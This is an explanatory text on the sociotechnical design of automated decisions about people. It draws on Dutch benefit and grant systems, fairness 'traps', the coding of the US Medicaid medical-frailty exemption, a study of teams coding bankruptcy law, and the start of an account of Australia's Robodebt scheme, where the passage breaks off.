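# Sociotechnical design of automated decisions about people: grey cases, human judgement and discretion

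## Why an automated decision about a person is more than a technical matter

An automated decision about a person is one that software makes or influences by supplying a score, a flag or a recommendation. Public agencies use such decisions to award benefits, assess taxes and issue fines, and banks use them to grant or refuse credit. The results come from the interaction of people, rules, an organisation and technology, which researchers together call a sociotechnical system.

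Child benefit in the Netherlands is one of the simpler examples. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) follows a claim from its start. Parents register a birth with their municipality, which enters the child in a population database. The database passes the details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, and the bank's software fills in an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the software had tagged the claim as a possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary facts. The outcome then goes to another agency, where computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

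Many people influenced that payment. Legislators set the ages at which the amount changes. A municipal clerk recorded the birth. Programmers turned the law into code, and someone judged that births abroad were too complicated or expensive to program. Whoever wrote the fraud rules decided which parents would wait for a civil servant. The parents either spotted a mistake on the pre-filled form or missed it, and if they objected, an official and perhaps a judge reconsidered the claim.

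Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. A credit reference agency compiled the plumber's file from other lenders' reports. The bank's statisticians chose what to predict, perhaps a missed payment within twelve months, and fitted their model to the histories of earlier borrowers. A manager set the cut-off, the score at which the automated outcome changes from yes to no. A web designer put a box for monthly salary on the form, but the plumber has no monthly salary. The bank may or may not have a loan officer who takes phone calls. If another firm once reported a debt by mistake, the plumber can lose the loan even though the bank's code is correct.

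### Three kinds of software

These two examples use different kinds of software. Child benefit runs on coded rules, which programmers write as "if this, then that" instructions using criteria that officials or legislators have already settled. The same input always gives the same output. The bank uses a statistical score, a number that estimates how likely an event is based on past cases, and someone must set a cut-off before the score can determine a decision. A third kind of system uses a language model, software trained on very large amounts of text, to read a doctor's letter or a bundle of bank statements and then summarise it, classify it or recommend an outcome. A language model can process a sentence that doesn't fit any box on a form, but it can also misread it.

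*When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) draws a related distinction based on where the decision rule comes from. People may write the rule by hand, a computer may learn to imitate people's past informal judgements, as in essay marking, or a computer may find a rule in data that predicts some outcome. Language models that read case files come closest to imitation, although an agency can steer one with written instructions without training it on its own past decisions. The source of the rule affects how it can fail. A coded rule can fail because a programmer misread the policy, or because the policy was vague and the programmer filled the gap without saying so. A predictive rule can be free of programming errors and still predict the wrong thing. Many organisations combine these kinds of rule. A lender might use a language model to extract income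 from bank statements, a statistical model to score the applicant and a coded rule to reject anyone under eighteen.

### Coal mines and the idea of joint design

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining, which Trist (1981) describes first-hand in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, was looking for ways of working that could raise output without much new capital. In the newly nationalised mines, productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual way of working in a new seam, the Haighmoor.

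Before mechanisation, small groups of miners carried out the whole cycle of work themselves. Mechanised "longwall" mining replaced them with large groups of men who each did one task, coordinated by supervisors. In the Haighmoor seam, better control of the roof allowed a shorter face. A manager devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, proposed how to staff it. Groups swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Trist reports high productivity, few accidents and little absence there, while the usual problems continued in the conventional parts of the same pit. *Socio Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, dates the sociotechnical approach from Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of longwall mining.

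Trist concluded that the work could be organised in more than one way around the same machinery, and that both output and job satisfaction depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted together. The design goal that follows is joint optimisation, which Mumford explains in *Socio-Technical Design* as designing the social and technical sides together and giving them equal weight wherever possible, instead of choosing the machine first and fitting people around it.

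The Haighmoor comparison has obvious limits as evidence. The seam differed from the rest of the pit in its roof and layout as well as its work groups, and the main witness was also the theory's founder. *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978) re-examined the early case studies and argued that the groups' autonomy was limited and subordinate to economic objectives. Mumford counts between 500 and 1,000 work improvement projects in Swedish industry by 1973, but few of that decade's efforts, in Sweden or elsewhere, had long-term success, and companies went back to bureaucracy as the safer choice. The theory is also hard to apply to benefits and loans because the people being decided about, unlike coal, have interests. A benefits office could have contented staff and high output and still refuse people who are entitled to money, so the claimant has to count as part of the system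 rather than as its raw material.

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed this tradition into nine design principles in 1976. Three of them apply directly to automated decisions. One is "minimal critical specification", which means that designers should specify only what is essential. A benefits agency following it would set the income limit but leave open how claimants prove their income, so that a market trader without payslips could bring an account book.

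Cherns also held that the people who first meet a problem should correct it, as close as possible to where it arises. The Dutch agencies show how hard this becomes once computers are linked. Zouridis and colleagues found that most of the software had difficulty applying corrections retroactively. When an official withdrew a decision that the software had stored as a short code, nobody could delete the code; staff could only attach a note that it was wrong. Meanwhile, other agencies were using the same data for their own decisions.

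The last of the three, "incompletion", holds that design never ends, because new conditions keep arriving. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* links it to minimal specification, because a design that fixes only the essentials keeps options open for future staff and events. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a summary of the 1976 paper, notes that Cherns argued for these ideas on grounds of efficiency and reliability, not on moral grounds. But applying them to decisions about people raises a moral question, because if designers let staff decide how to do the work, two staff members may do it differently and give different answers to claimants in the same position.

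### Discretion, and where it goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the standard account of that problem, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". These workers have discretion, the authority to choose between outcomes that the rules permit. Judgement, by contrast, is the weighing of a case's particulars to reach a decision that no formula fixes. A caseworker, a frontline official who handles individual claims, can have plenty of discretion but lack the time to exercise judgement.

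Lipsky argues that adding rules does not remove discretion and may even increase it. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only enforce them selectively. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. Others call for a response to the person, because the public wants agencies to be impartial but also compassionate in special circumstances. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them. But Lipsky notes that caseloads are too heavy for individual attention, so workers invent shortcuts and, at worst, give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Prison guards could report an inmate for "silent insolence", which might mean a dirty look.

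In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that computers had moved this power elsewhere. They traced the history of Dutch student grants. Officials had once known many of their applicants and could set the amount case by case. They awarded women less on the ground that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for college too. Computers came in during the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But printed letters required standard categories, which required standard assessments, which in turn required standard questions. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official looked at an application only if the student formally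 objected.

Speeding fines changed in the same way, but more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera recorded the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of automation a "system-level bureaucracy". Its software designers and legal staff choose definitions, give vague terms a fixed meaning and decide which databases to connect, and those choices determine what people receive. The designers of the student grant software, for example, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every applicant, not just one caseworker's caseload,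 until somebody successfully challenges it.

The claim has limits, some of them set by its authors. It concerns "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and it fits laws with an if/then structure much better than laws that ask an official to weigh interests. It rests on two cases from one country. Zouridis and colleagues later added child benefit and income tax, where the computer decided about 90 per cent of 11 million yearly returns, but they also report contrary findings. Inspectors who worked with new enforcement software found ways to protect their freedom of action. Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that frontline discretion survives computerisation but becomes harder to see. Evans and Harris, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, likewise find that Lipsky's analysis remains relevant to social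 work. Designers probably gain discretion while caseworkers keep some of theirs, since somebody still decides how to record a person's complicated circumstances on a form. None of these studies covers banks, but the argument probably extends to them by analogy, because somebody must also turn a bank's credit policy into software.

The case for leaving discretion with front-line staff is that people notice things a form has no room for. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an American system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none. The assessor could see the facts but had no way to make them count, so having a person present was not enough protection. Similarly, an applicant can tell a loan officer that a credit file contains an error, while an online form may have nowhere to say so.

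The student who lost a grant over a car illustrates the case against discretion. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, distinguish two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply the criteria inconsistently, or because the criteria have no good reason behind them. Coding a rule largely removes inconsistency but does not fix a bad criterion. If programmers had coded the deduction for sewing, every woman student would have lost money, with no exceptions and no one to plead with. Lipsky observed that reformers limit discretion in one period and restore it in the next. Much of the disagreement eases once two kinds of case are separated, because discretion can only add variation where the rule and the facts settle the answer, and is valuable where they leave it open.

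### Five ways to mistake the software for the system

Designers who worry about bias among front-line staff often try to build fairness into the software. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this usually goes wrong in one of five ways, which they call "traps". Computer scientists work by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. The paper argues that fairness belongs to whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so nobody can establish it by examining the component alone. Its examples come mainly from bail and hiring, but each trap has a counterpart in benefits or lending.

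The framing trap is the failure to model the entire system over which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a fraud model flags 10 per cent of benefit claims from each of two groups, and its makers call it even-handed. Caseworkers then dismiss half of the flags in the first group and a fifth in the second. The agency therefore investigates 5 per cent of claims from the first group and 8 per cent from the second, even though the model flagged both at the same rate. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who may ignore a risk score, depart from it in biased ways or follow it too readily (automation bias).

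A bank falls into the portability trap when it moves a model from one social setting to another without asking what has changed. For example, it might build a model to predict loan defaults using data on salaried city workers, then buy a lender whose customers are farmers. Four months without income is a warning sign for a salaried worker, but it is normal for a farmer in spring. Statistical methods can adapt a model to new data, but they treat the difference as a shift in the numbers and miss changes in custom, law or local practice.

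The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a mathematical definition of fairness as all there is to fairness. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. If a bank adopted this rule and approved 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from the other, it would pass, with a ratio of 0.83. But the ratio does not show whether a refused applicant had a chance to correct a false entry in a credit file. Even in employment law, the 80 per cent rule is only the first step, and the next is to consider whether the employer's test was necessary for the job and whether a less discriminatory one would have worked as well.

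New technology also changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. A benefits agency that introduces a score for the risk of overpayment soon has a figure for overpayments but none for people who receive too little or never apply. Managers can easily start to set priorities by that figure, and caseworkers learn which mistakes attract attention. Selbst and colleagues raise the same worry about sentencing, where a score for dangerousness may crowd out rehabilitation and the other purposes of punishment. They present this as a possible consequence and do not measure it.

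The last is the solutionism trap, the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. An agency might build a model to predict which claimants will miss the deadline for sending in a certificate. If the certificate adds nothing to the decision, the agency could stop asking for it and would not need the model.

The paper is a conceptual argument and gives no estimate of how often designers fall into each trap. Selbst and colleagues concede that nobody can model an entire society before writing code, and suggest drawing the boundary of the design around at least one technical element and one social one, such as a score and the people who will act on it. They add that designers should state where they drew the boundary, so that users know what a claim of fairness covers.

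### Why some cases have no clear answer

A grey case is one in which the rule, the facts or the prediction does not settle the right answer. Cases turn grey for five reasons: missing or disputed facts, uncertain predictions, vague words in the rule, circumstances that nobody foresaw, and conflicting aims. Organisations often respond to all five by collecting more data, which helps with only some of them.

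More information helps most when facts are missing or disputed. For example, a claimant may report that a partner moved out in March, while the landlord's records list two tenants until June. A dated tenancy agreement for the partner's new flat would probably settle the question. The Social Insurance Bank sends many foreign births to civil servants because the data are not available in digital form. Some disputes remain however many records are collected, because the records contradict each other and someone has to decide which to believe.

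More data can make a prediction less uncertain, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If 100 loan applicants each have an estimated 20 per cent chance of default, about 20 of them will fail to repay. With better data, the bank might divide them into 60 people with a 10 per cent chance and 40 with a 35 per cent chance. If it refuses the 40, it avoids about 14 defaults and turns away about 26 people who would have repaid. The bank could divide the groups again with further data, but repayment depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as an illness next winter. A loan officer cannot foresee these events either, but may learn a present fact that the model lacked.

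Some rules use vague words. Dutch officials had to decide whether a student's parents counted as "unwilling to pay", and a bank's policy may ask for "stable" income. Lawyers call this open texture. A database of ten thousand earlier decisions would show how officials have applied such a phrase, but not whether they applied it correctly. That depends on what the rule ought to mean, and someone with the authority to decide that has to do so.

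A clearly worded rule can still fail in circumstances its designers did not foresee. The amputee, for example, literally had no foot problems. Designers who learn of the case can add a question about amputation, which is a good reason to record such cases and treat a design as unfinished, but past data cannot provide a list of future surprises. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out, designers of software with fixed criteria must choose in advance everything that will count. A language model is less confined to fixed criteria, but it still needs an instruction or a person to establish when a rule's purpose should prevail over its wording.

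Conflicting aims remain even when everyone agrees on the facts and the meaning of the rule. A benefits agency wants to pay quickly but also to avoid paying the wrong people. A bank wants few losses but may also want, or have a legal duty, to serve people with no credit history. The agency can use data to estimate how many wrong payments an extra week of checks would prevent and how many families it would leave without money for that week. How to weigh the two is a choice for legislators or senior managers. If they leave it open, caseworkers will make that choice in each claim, or a programmer will build a single answer into the system.

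## Writing eligibility rules as software

Legislators write statutes for people to interpret, so an agency that automates a benefit has to turn the statute into instructions a machine can carry out. This usually happens in stages. Officials add detail to the statute in a regulation and write a manual for staff. Analysts turn the manual into a specification, a list of what the software must do. Programmers turn the specification into code and check it against test cases. People make choices at each stage, some of which change who qualifies.

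The new work requirement in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a current example. From 1 January 2027, adults subject to it must work or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, to keep their insurance. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 18.5 million adults could have to prove this unless they qualify for an exemption. One exemption is for people who are "medically frail". State computer systems will do much of the checking.

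### From statute to test cases

The statute lists five groups that the exemption must include: people who are blind or disabled, people with a substance use disorder, people with a "disabling" mental disorder, people whose disability significantly impairs a daily activity such as dressing, and people with a "serious or complex" medical condition. Congress left the rest of the definition to the health secretary.

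In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, issued the regulation, *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). It exempted members of the five groups only if their condition also "significantly impairs" their ability to meet the work requirement. CMS reasoned that the word "frail" implies reduced capacity, and that relying on a diagnosis alone would exempt people who can manage 80 hours a month. CMS also left out anyone who had been in recovery from a substance use disorder for five years or more, because their risk of relapse is by then similar to other people's.

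Neither condition appears in the statute. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge in Boston blocked the impairment test on 29 October 2026 (AP, *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*, 2026). The work requirement still stands. CMS could appeal, according to Pifer Parduhn's *Judge strikes down CMS ‘medical frailty’ policy for Medicaid work requirements* (2026).

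At the manual stage, a state has to turn "serious or complex" into something that staff and computers can look up. The health research organisation KFF explains in *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) that states must draw up lists of qualifying conditions, generally as standard medical billing codes. This stage removes meaning, because a code can record that a patient has rheumatoid arthritis without recording whether the patient can hold a saucepan.

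Suppose an analyst specifies that a person is exempt if a listed diagnosis code appears on at least two medical bills in the past twelve months. The analyst chose two because doctors sometimes enter a code when they are only testing for a disease. The precaution is sensible, but it has no basis in the law, and it denies the exemption to a patient who sees a specialist once a year.

The programmer then comes across a case that the specification does not cover, an applicant with no medical bills. If the code treats an empty record as "no condition", the applicant has to find work, but if it treats the record as "unknown", the applicant is asked a question instead. The programmer may not realise that choosing between the two is a policy decision.

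Test cases are invented claimants, each paired with the answer the software should give. They can catch all of these problems, but only if somebody who knows the law works out the answers independently. If a programmer misreads the manual and also writes the tests, the software and the tests will contain the same mistake, and the software will pass.

### Rules, standards and open texture

Some provisions lose less than others when they are written as software. "Income below $1,800 a month" is what lawyers call a rule, because legislators have decided in advance what counts and an official only has to find the facts. "Good cause" for missing an appointment is a standard, which names a general consideration and leaves someone to decide in each case what satisfies it. Many provisions mix the two. In the frailty exemption, "serious or complex" is much closer to a standard, while blindness is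 close to a pure rule because the statute borrows a definition from social security law: central vision of 20/200 or less in the better eye with a correcting lens.

The wording of a rule can also leave it unclear whether the rule covers a particular case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of language. He argued that it arises because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and have not decided what they want to happen in an unexpected case until it comes up.

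The income limit has the same problem. If a claimant's sister pays the electricity bill directly, is that income? A longer definition could settle that question but still leave it unclear whether a supermarket refund in vouchers counts. A caseworker can leave such questions until a real claimant raises one. Software has to handle every input, even if only by referring the case to a person, so a programmer who does not plan for a doubtful case decides it by accident.

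### Three ways to code "medically frail"

A state could identify medically frail people from a list of diagnoses, patterns in their medical claims (the bills that doctors and hospitals send to the insurer), or what people declare about themselves, and each method leads to different mistakes.

| Method | Whom it tends to miss | Whom it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis list | People with no diagnosis, or whose doctor used a code that is not on the list | People whose listed condition is too mild to be "serious" or "disabling" |
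| Claims data, such as hospital stays and prescriptions | New applicants, and people who avoid or cannot afford treatment | People who were very ill ten months ago and have since recovered |
| Self-declaration | People who do not think of themselves as frail, or who overlook the question | People who misunderstand the question or lie |

Federal rules require states to check the previous twelve months of claims before they ask the person for anything. That spares many sick people the paperwork, but KFF expects the data to miss many others. Doctors record conditions inconsistently, and mental illness and difficulty with everyday tasks are particularly hard to identify from billing records. A doctor's letter could supply the missing evidence, but when New Hampshire tried an earlier work requirement, primary care doctors often resisted signing forms that declared their patients unable to work.

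States also disagree about whether to take a person's word. The federal rule allows self-declaration throughout 2027 where a state has no reliable data, and from 2028 only once in each period of enrolment. Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Ohio bar it from the start, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026). Jonathan Ingram of the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group that lobbies for such bans, calls self-declaration "fraud-by-design". People who lie on the form risk prosecution for perjury, although charges are rare. KFF's Jennifer Tolbert points out that some people apply for Medicaid because they cannot afford a doctor, yet these states will first ask them for a doctor's evidence. A person who is ill but has no medical records could therefore get a different answer in Ohio than in a state that accepts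 declarations.

Nobody can measure the accuracy of any of these methods without first choosing a reading of the law. For example, a diagnosis list would exempt a person with a diagnosed alcohol use disorder who has no job but could hold one. That exemption would have been wrong under the June regulation, which did not count the person as frail, but it is correct under the statute without the impairment test.

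The change in interpretation was also expensive, because states had been building their systems for months when the regulation appeared. Pradhan and Liss report that it would force states to scrap much of that work less than seven months before the deadline. The judge accepted this as a separate harm, citing the "costly and intensive alterations to their eligibility verification systems". KFF expects the ruling, if it holds, to simplify the checks and reduce the number of people who lose insurance over paperwork (*Court Decision Eases Burden of Proof to Qualify for Medical Frailty Exclusion*, 2026). A state that kept its definition of frailty in one replaceable part of its software would spend less on the next change.

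The regulation also gave states a reason to be strict. Federal auditors may inspect the lists, and KFF notes that a state can face financial penalties if it exempts people on little evidence that their condition prevents them from complying. Officials who fear a penalty will probably leave doubtful conditions off the list.

### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy statute

Few researchers have watched people turn law into code. For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams up to five hours to build a web tool from an extract of the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The researchers recorded the participants' screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds.

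The extract lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy, including child support, alimony, debts from fraud, and certain education debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so this part of the rule is precise. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may be able to get rid of the loan.

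Thirteen of the fifteen tools got this part wrong. Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair said this did not seem right but took it to be what the text meant. Others believed anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped there and did not check for student loans.

Adding a law student did not prevent these errors, which appeared in five of the six mixed teams and eight of the nine others. The law students made no mistakes when they discussed the statute directly, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave the programmers had gaps. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud. The programmers treated these documents as final. When a law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in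 the outline, and the pair did not change the tool. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each file of code did, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. The successful pair of computer scientists disagreed about the statute, looked it up and argued until they settled the question. In both teams, the partners questioned each other's reading instead of handing over a document, though two teams are too few to prove that this is a remedy.

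None of the computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six teams copied the phrase into a question and left users to decide whether they qualified. Two used a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. One left the exception out, so its tool showed every student debtor as still owing the loan after bankruptcy.

The law students did see the ambiguity, and five of the six mixed teams resolved it by making the test stricter. Many replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can check an income figure. But judges have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Another tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although courts allow debtors small comforts such as a pet. The law students had assumed that a computer needs sharp categories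 and chose the sharpest ones available. The sixth mixed team refused to code "minimal standard of living" and told users to see a lawyer.

Half of the mixed teams used only the tougher of the two tests that American courts apply. There is a case for that choice, since most federal appeals courts follow that test. Replacing the test's wording with the poverty line is harder to defend, because the poverty line is a narrower standard than those courts have applied.

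After finishing, 16 of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen computer scientists and no law students agreed that court clerks without legal training could use it to decide cases. The two computer scientists who had discussed the statute at length with a law student disagreed, and one of them was on the mixed team whose tool was correct.

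The participants were students and recent graduates who worked for a few hours on one American statute, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. Six mixed teams are also too few to detect a small benefit from including a lawyer. The trials took place in 2021, before programmers commonly used language models to draft code. The study is still good evidence that a team can misread a clear provision and be confident in its tool after testing it.

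### Lawyers who write code also disagree

Perhaps people with legal training should write the code themselves. In an experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week they worked separately on the exceptions for research, criticism, satire and news reporting. Before the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, and then coded other sections separately.

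On average, any two coders shared about 4 per cent of their basic terms, such as "is a person", in the first week and 58 per cent in the second. Almost none of their complete rules matched in either week. Much of the difference was superficial, since two programs can express the same rule in different words. After the researchers tidied up spelling, tenses and small words, the coders shared 40 per cent of terms and 17 per cent of rules in the first week, and 85 per cent of terms and 39 per cent of rules in the second.

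Some of the remaining differences could affect a legal outcome. The Act protects fair use of a work for "research or study". One coder treated this as a single condition and another split it in two, which better matches the approach of a court that had considered research and study separately. The same section lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider. One of the three coders recorded these as ordinary facts, which left out the obligation to consider them.

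The experiment had only three coders, who worked on different sections each week, so it cannot show how much the meeting helped. But the coders wrote different rules even with a shared vocabulary. An agency that gives different chapters of a benefits law to different programmers should expect the same, and will need someone to compare how they interpret the law as well as the terms they use.

### Should agencies automate only precise laws?

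Escher and colleagues object to a common reply to these failures, that agencies should automate precise laws and leave vague ones to people. They argue that laws are not labelled as precise or vague, and that their teams failed on the precise part. They also cite earlier work in which programmers wrote different code even for speed limits.

Labelling may be easier than this suggests. Another experiment asked 26 participants to mark the open-textured words in legal texts. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four people were enough to flag much the same clauses as a group of 24. Unlike the computer scientists who missed "undue hardship", these participants had been asked to look for open texture. An agency could give a few people the same search as a separate task before programming starts.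 They would still miss some of the open texture Hart described, because a word can seem clear until an unusual case arises.

Eight test cases would have exposed the bankruptcy tools that mishandled people with several debts. Leaving hardship aside, three kinds of debt can occur in only eight combinations, including none at all, and a lawyer could write down the right answer for each in an afternoon. No such list is possible for "undue hardship", because lawyers themselves disagree about the answers. Software can still apply a precise provision wrongly, but testing can find the mistakes. That is a good reason for an agency to begin with precise provisions, provided that someone with legal knowledge writes the tests.

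A more ambitious reply is to write laws with software in mind. The "rules as code" movement wants governments to publish rules in a form that computers can use. Diver explains in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that its supporters disagree about how far to go. Some only want to tag legal texts to make them searchable, or to test draft laws with software. Others want governments to supply official code to businesses and benefit offices. In the most far-reaching version, the legislature would enact the code itself and computers would enforce it.

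Drafting legal text and code together lets programmers raise ambiguities with legislators, who have the authority to resolve them, while there is still time to do so. For example, a programmer might ask whether "income" includes a one-off gift, or which earlier paragraph a cross-reference points to.

But legislators sometimes use vague phrases deliberately, because they want the law to apply to circumstances and technologies that do not exist yet, or because they want an official to consider the individual person. Diver argues that law protects people partly because they can dispute what a rule should mean in their situation, and that enforcement by code can remove the opportunity to do so. This objection is strong against code that takes effect with no way to challenge it, but weak against using software to find contradictions in a draft, because people still interpret the finished text.

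### What precision gains and what it costs

A precise rule lets people predict the result. A claimant who knows the income limit can work out whether an extra shift will end the benefit. An auditor can check a thousand decisions against the rule, and two offices applying it should reach the same answer. The rule also protects claimants from officials who apply their own criteria, like the Dutch head of department who refused a grant to a student because the student had a car.

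The drawback is that the rule fits its purpose less well. Under the June regulation, someone who was four years and eleven months into recovery from addiction could be exempt from the work requirement, but someone at five years and one month could not. CMS based the line on research about average relapse rates, so it is reasonable for the group but a poor guide to a particular person in the week after a bereavement. The poverty line in the bankruptcy tools has the same defect. It was about $30,000 for a household of four, so a family on $29,000 with no rent to pay would have passed, while a family on $31,000 with large medical bills would have failed.

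Precise rules don't have to err against claimants. A state could exempt everyone with a listed diagnosis and accept that some of them are able to work. Escher and colleagues found errors mainly against claimants, but they say only that this is worth investigating elsewhere. Designers can choose which error to prefer, and the choice depends on the consequences of each. Wrongly granting an exemption costs the state some months of insurance, while wrongly refusing one may leave a sick person without treatment.

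### What to do with the vague words

One option is to leave the vague term in the software as a question for a person. The Australian coders did this by putting an asterisk beside terms that needed interpretation, such as "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work, sometimes with a note to consult court decisions. It matters who gets the question. Six of the bankruptcy tools left "undue hardship" to be interpreted by users who had no way of knowing what courts mean by it. A claimant can say whether she can stand for an hour, and a trained caseworker can then judge whether that makes her condition serious.

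Another option is to code only the cases that qualify on any reasonable reading of the rule and refer everyone else to a person. Suppose 1,000 people claim to be medically frail, and existing records show beyond doubt that 400 of them are. The software exempts those 400 and sends the other 600 to caseworkers. At 20 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, compared with 333 hours if caseworkers handled all 1,000. This is safe only if the software cannot refuse anyone and people keep their insurance while they wait, since losing it during the wait would have the same effect as a refusal.

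An agency can also publish its interpretation: the list of diagnoses, the number of bills it requires and what the program does with an empty record. Claimants and their advisers could then spot a mistake before it affects everyone. With publication, the court challenge to the Dutch student grant software might have come sooner. But people may mistake the published version for the law. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose results people treat as legally accurate even when they are wrong.

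For the frailty exemption, a published safe minimum with referral is probably the best of these arrangements. Leaving every case to a caseworker would waste the records states already hold, and a strict published list would exclude people whose doctors never entered the right code. However, a safe minimum with referral depends on caseworkers who have the time and authority to consider the remaining 600. A state without such caseworkers would do better to widen the automatic exemption than to send people to an office that cannot review their cases.

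## Reducing a person's circumstances to data

A correctly coded rule can still give a wrong answer, because software applies the rule to a record of the person, and someone has to design that record. The designer chooses a unit (a person, a couple or a household), a period (a week, a month or a year), a source (the claimant, an employer or the tax office) and the values each field accepts. In *Striking the Balance*, a study of Swedish social security, Enqvist (2023) distinguishes factual accuracy, meaning that the data are true, from "structural accuracy", meaning that they are in a form the software can process. For example, a program that requires a date and a percentage cannot use a letter describing a bad back, even if everything in the letter is true.

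### How a field can decide a case

Suppose a benefit is open to single people with incomes below 1,000 a month and couples with joint incomes below 1,500. Ana earns nothing and lives with Ben, who earns 1,800. Ana qualifies if the agency records Ben as her flatmate, but not if it records him as her partner. Being classed as a couple also affects who controls the money. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, treats a couple as one unit and pays a single award into one bank account (Griffiths 2021, *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making*).

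The period over which income is measured can be just as decisive. Suppose the self-employed plumber who wanted a bank loan earned €36,000 over the past year but only €6,000 in the past three months. A bank that requires €2,500 a month will approve the loan if it looks at the year (€3,000 a month) and refuse it if it looks at the quarter (€2,000 a month). The yearly figure is probably the better guide for a three-year loan, but it is a poor guide for a benefit meant to pay for this fortnight's food.

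A worker and her employer can report the same earnings differently without either being dishonest. A cleaner who works in the last week of June and is paid in July may record the money as June income, while her employer reports it in July. Employers also make mistakes. Griffiths reports that HMRC, the British tax authority, has acknowledged data problems in about 10 per cent of payroll schemes, and that disputes over the earnings used for Universal Credit rose fourfold between 2017 and 2018. Self-employed people do not appear in the payroll data, so they must report their own earnings every month, and a late report can reduce the payment to nothing.

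The values a form permits matter most to people in unusual situations. When the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's auditors examined the online form for temporary parental benefit in 2019, they found that it had no free-text field. A parent with a complicated employment arrangement therefore had nowhere to explain it, even if it affected the amount due. Caseworkers in Ontario also had to fit each person into a set of menu options in their software, and *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes the complicated workarounds they used to regain some of their professional discretion.

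### Robodebt: a year's wages spread over every fortnight

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefit. The law tied each fortnight's benefit to that fortnight's income, but employers reported wages to the tax office as a total for the year or for a stated period of employment. The software divided this total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had declared.

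In an invented example, someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws a benefit of 600 a fortnight for the other 13. A recipient can earn 150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and the benefit falls by 60 per cent of any earnings above that. The person's wages for the year total 26,000, an average of 1,000 a fortnight.

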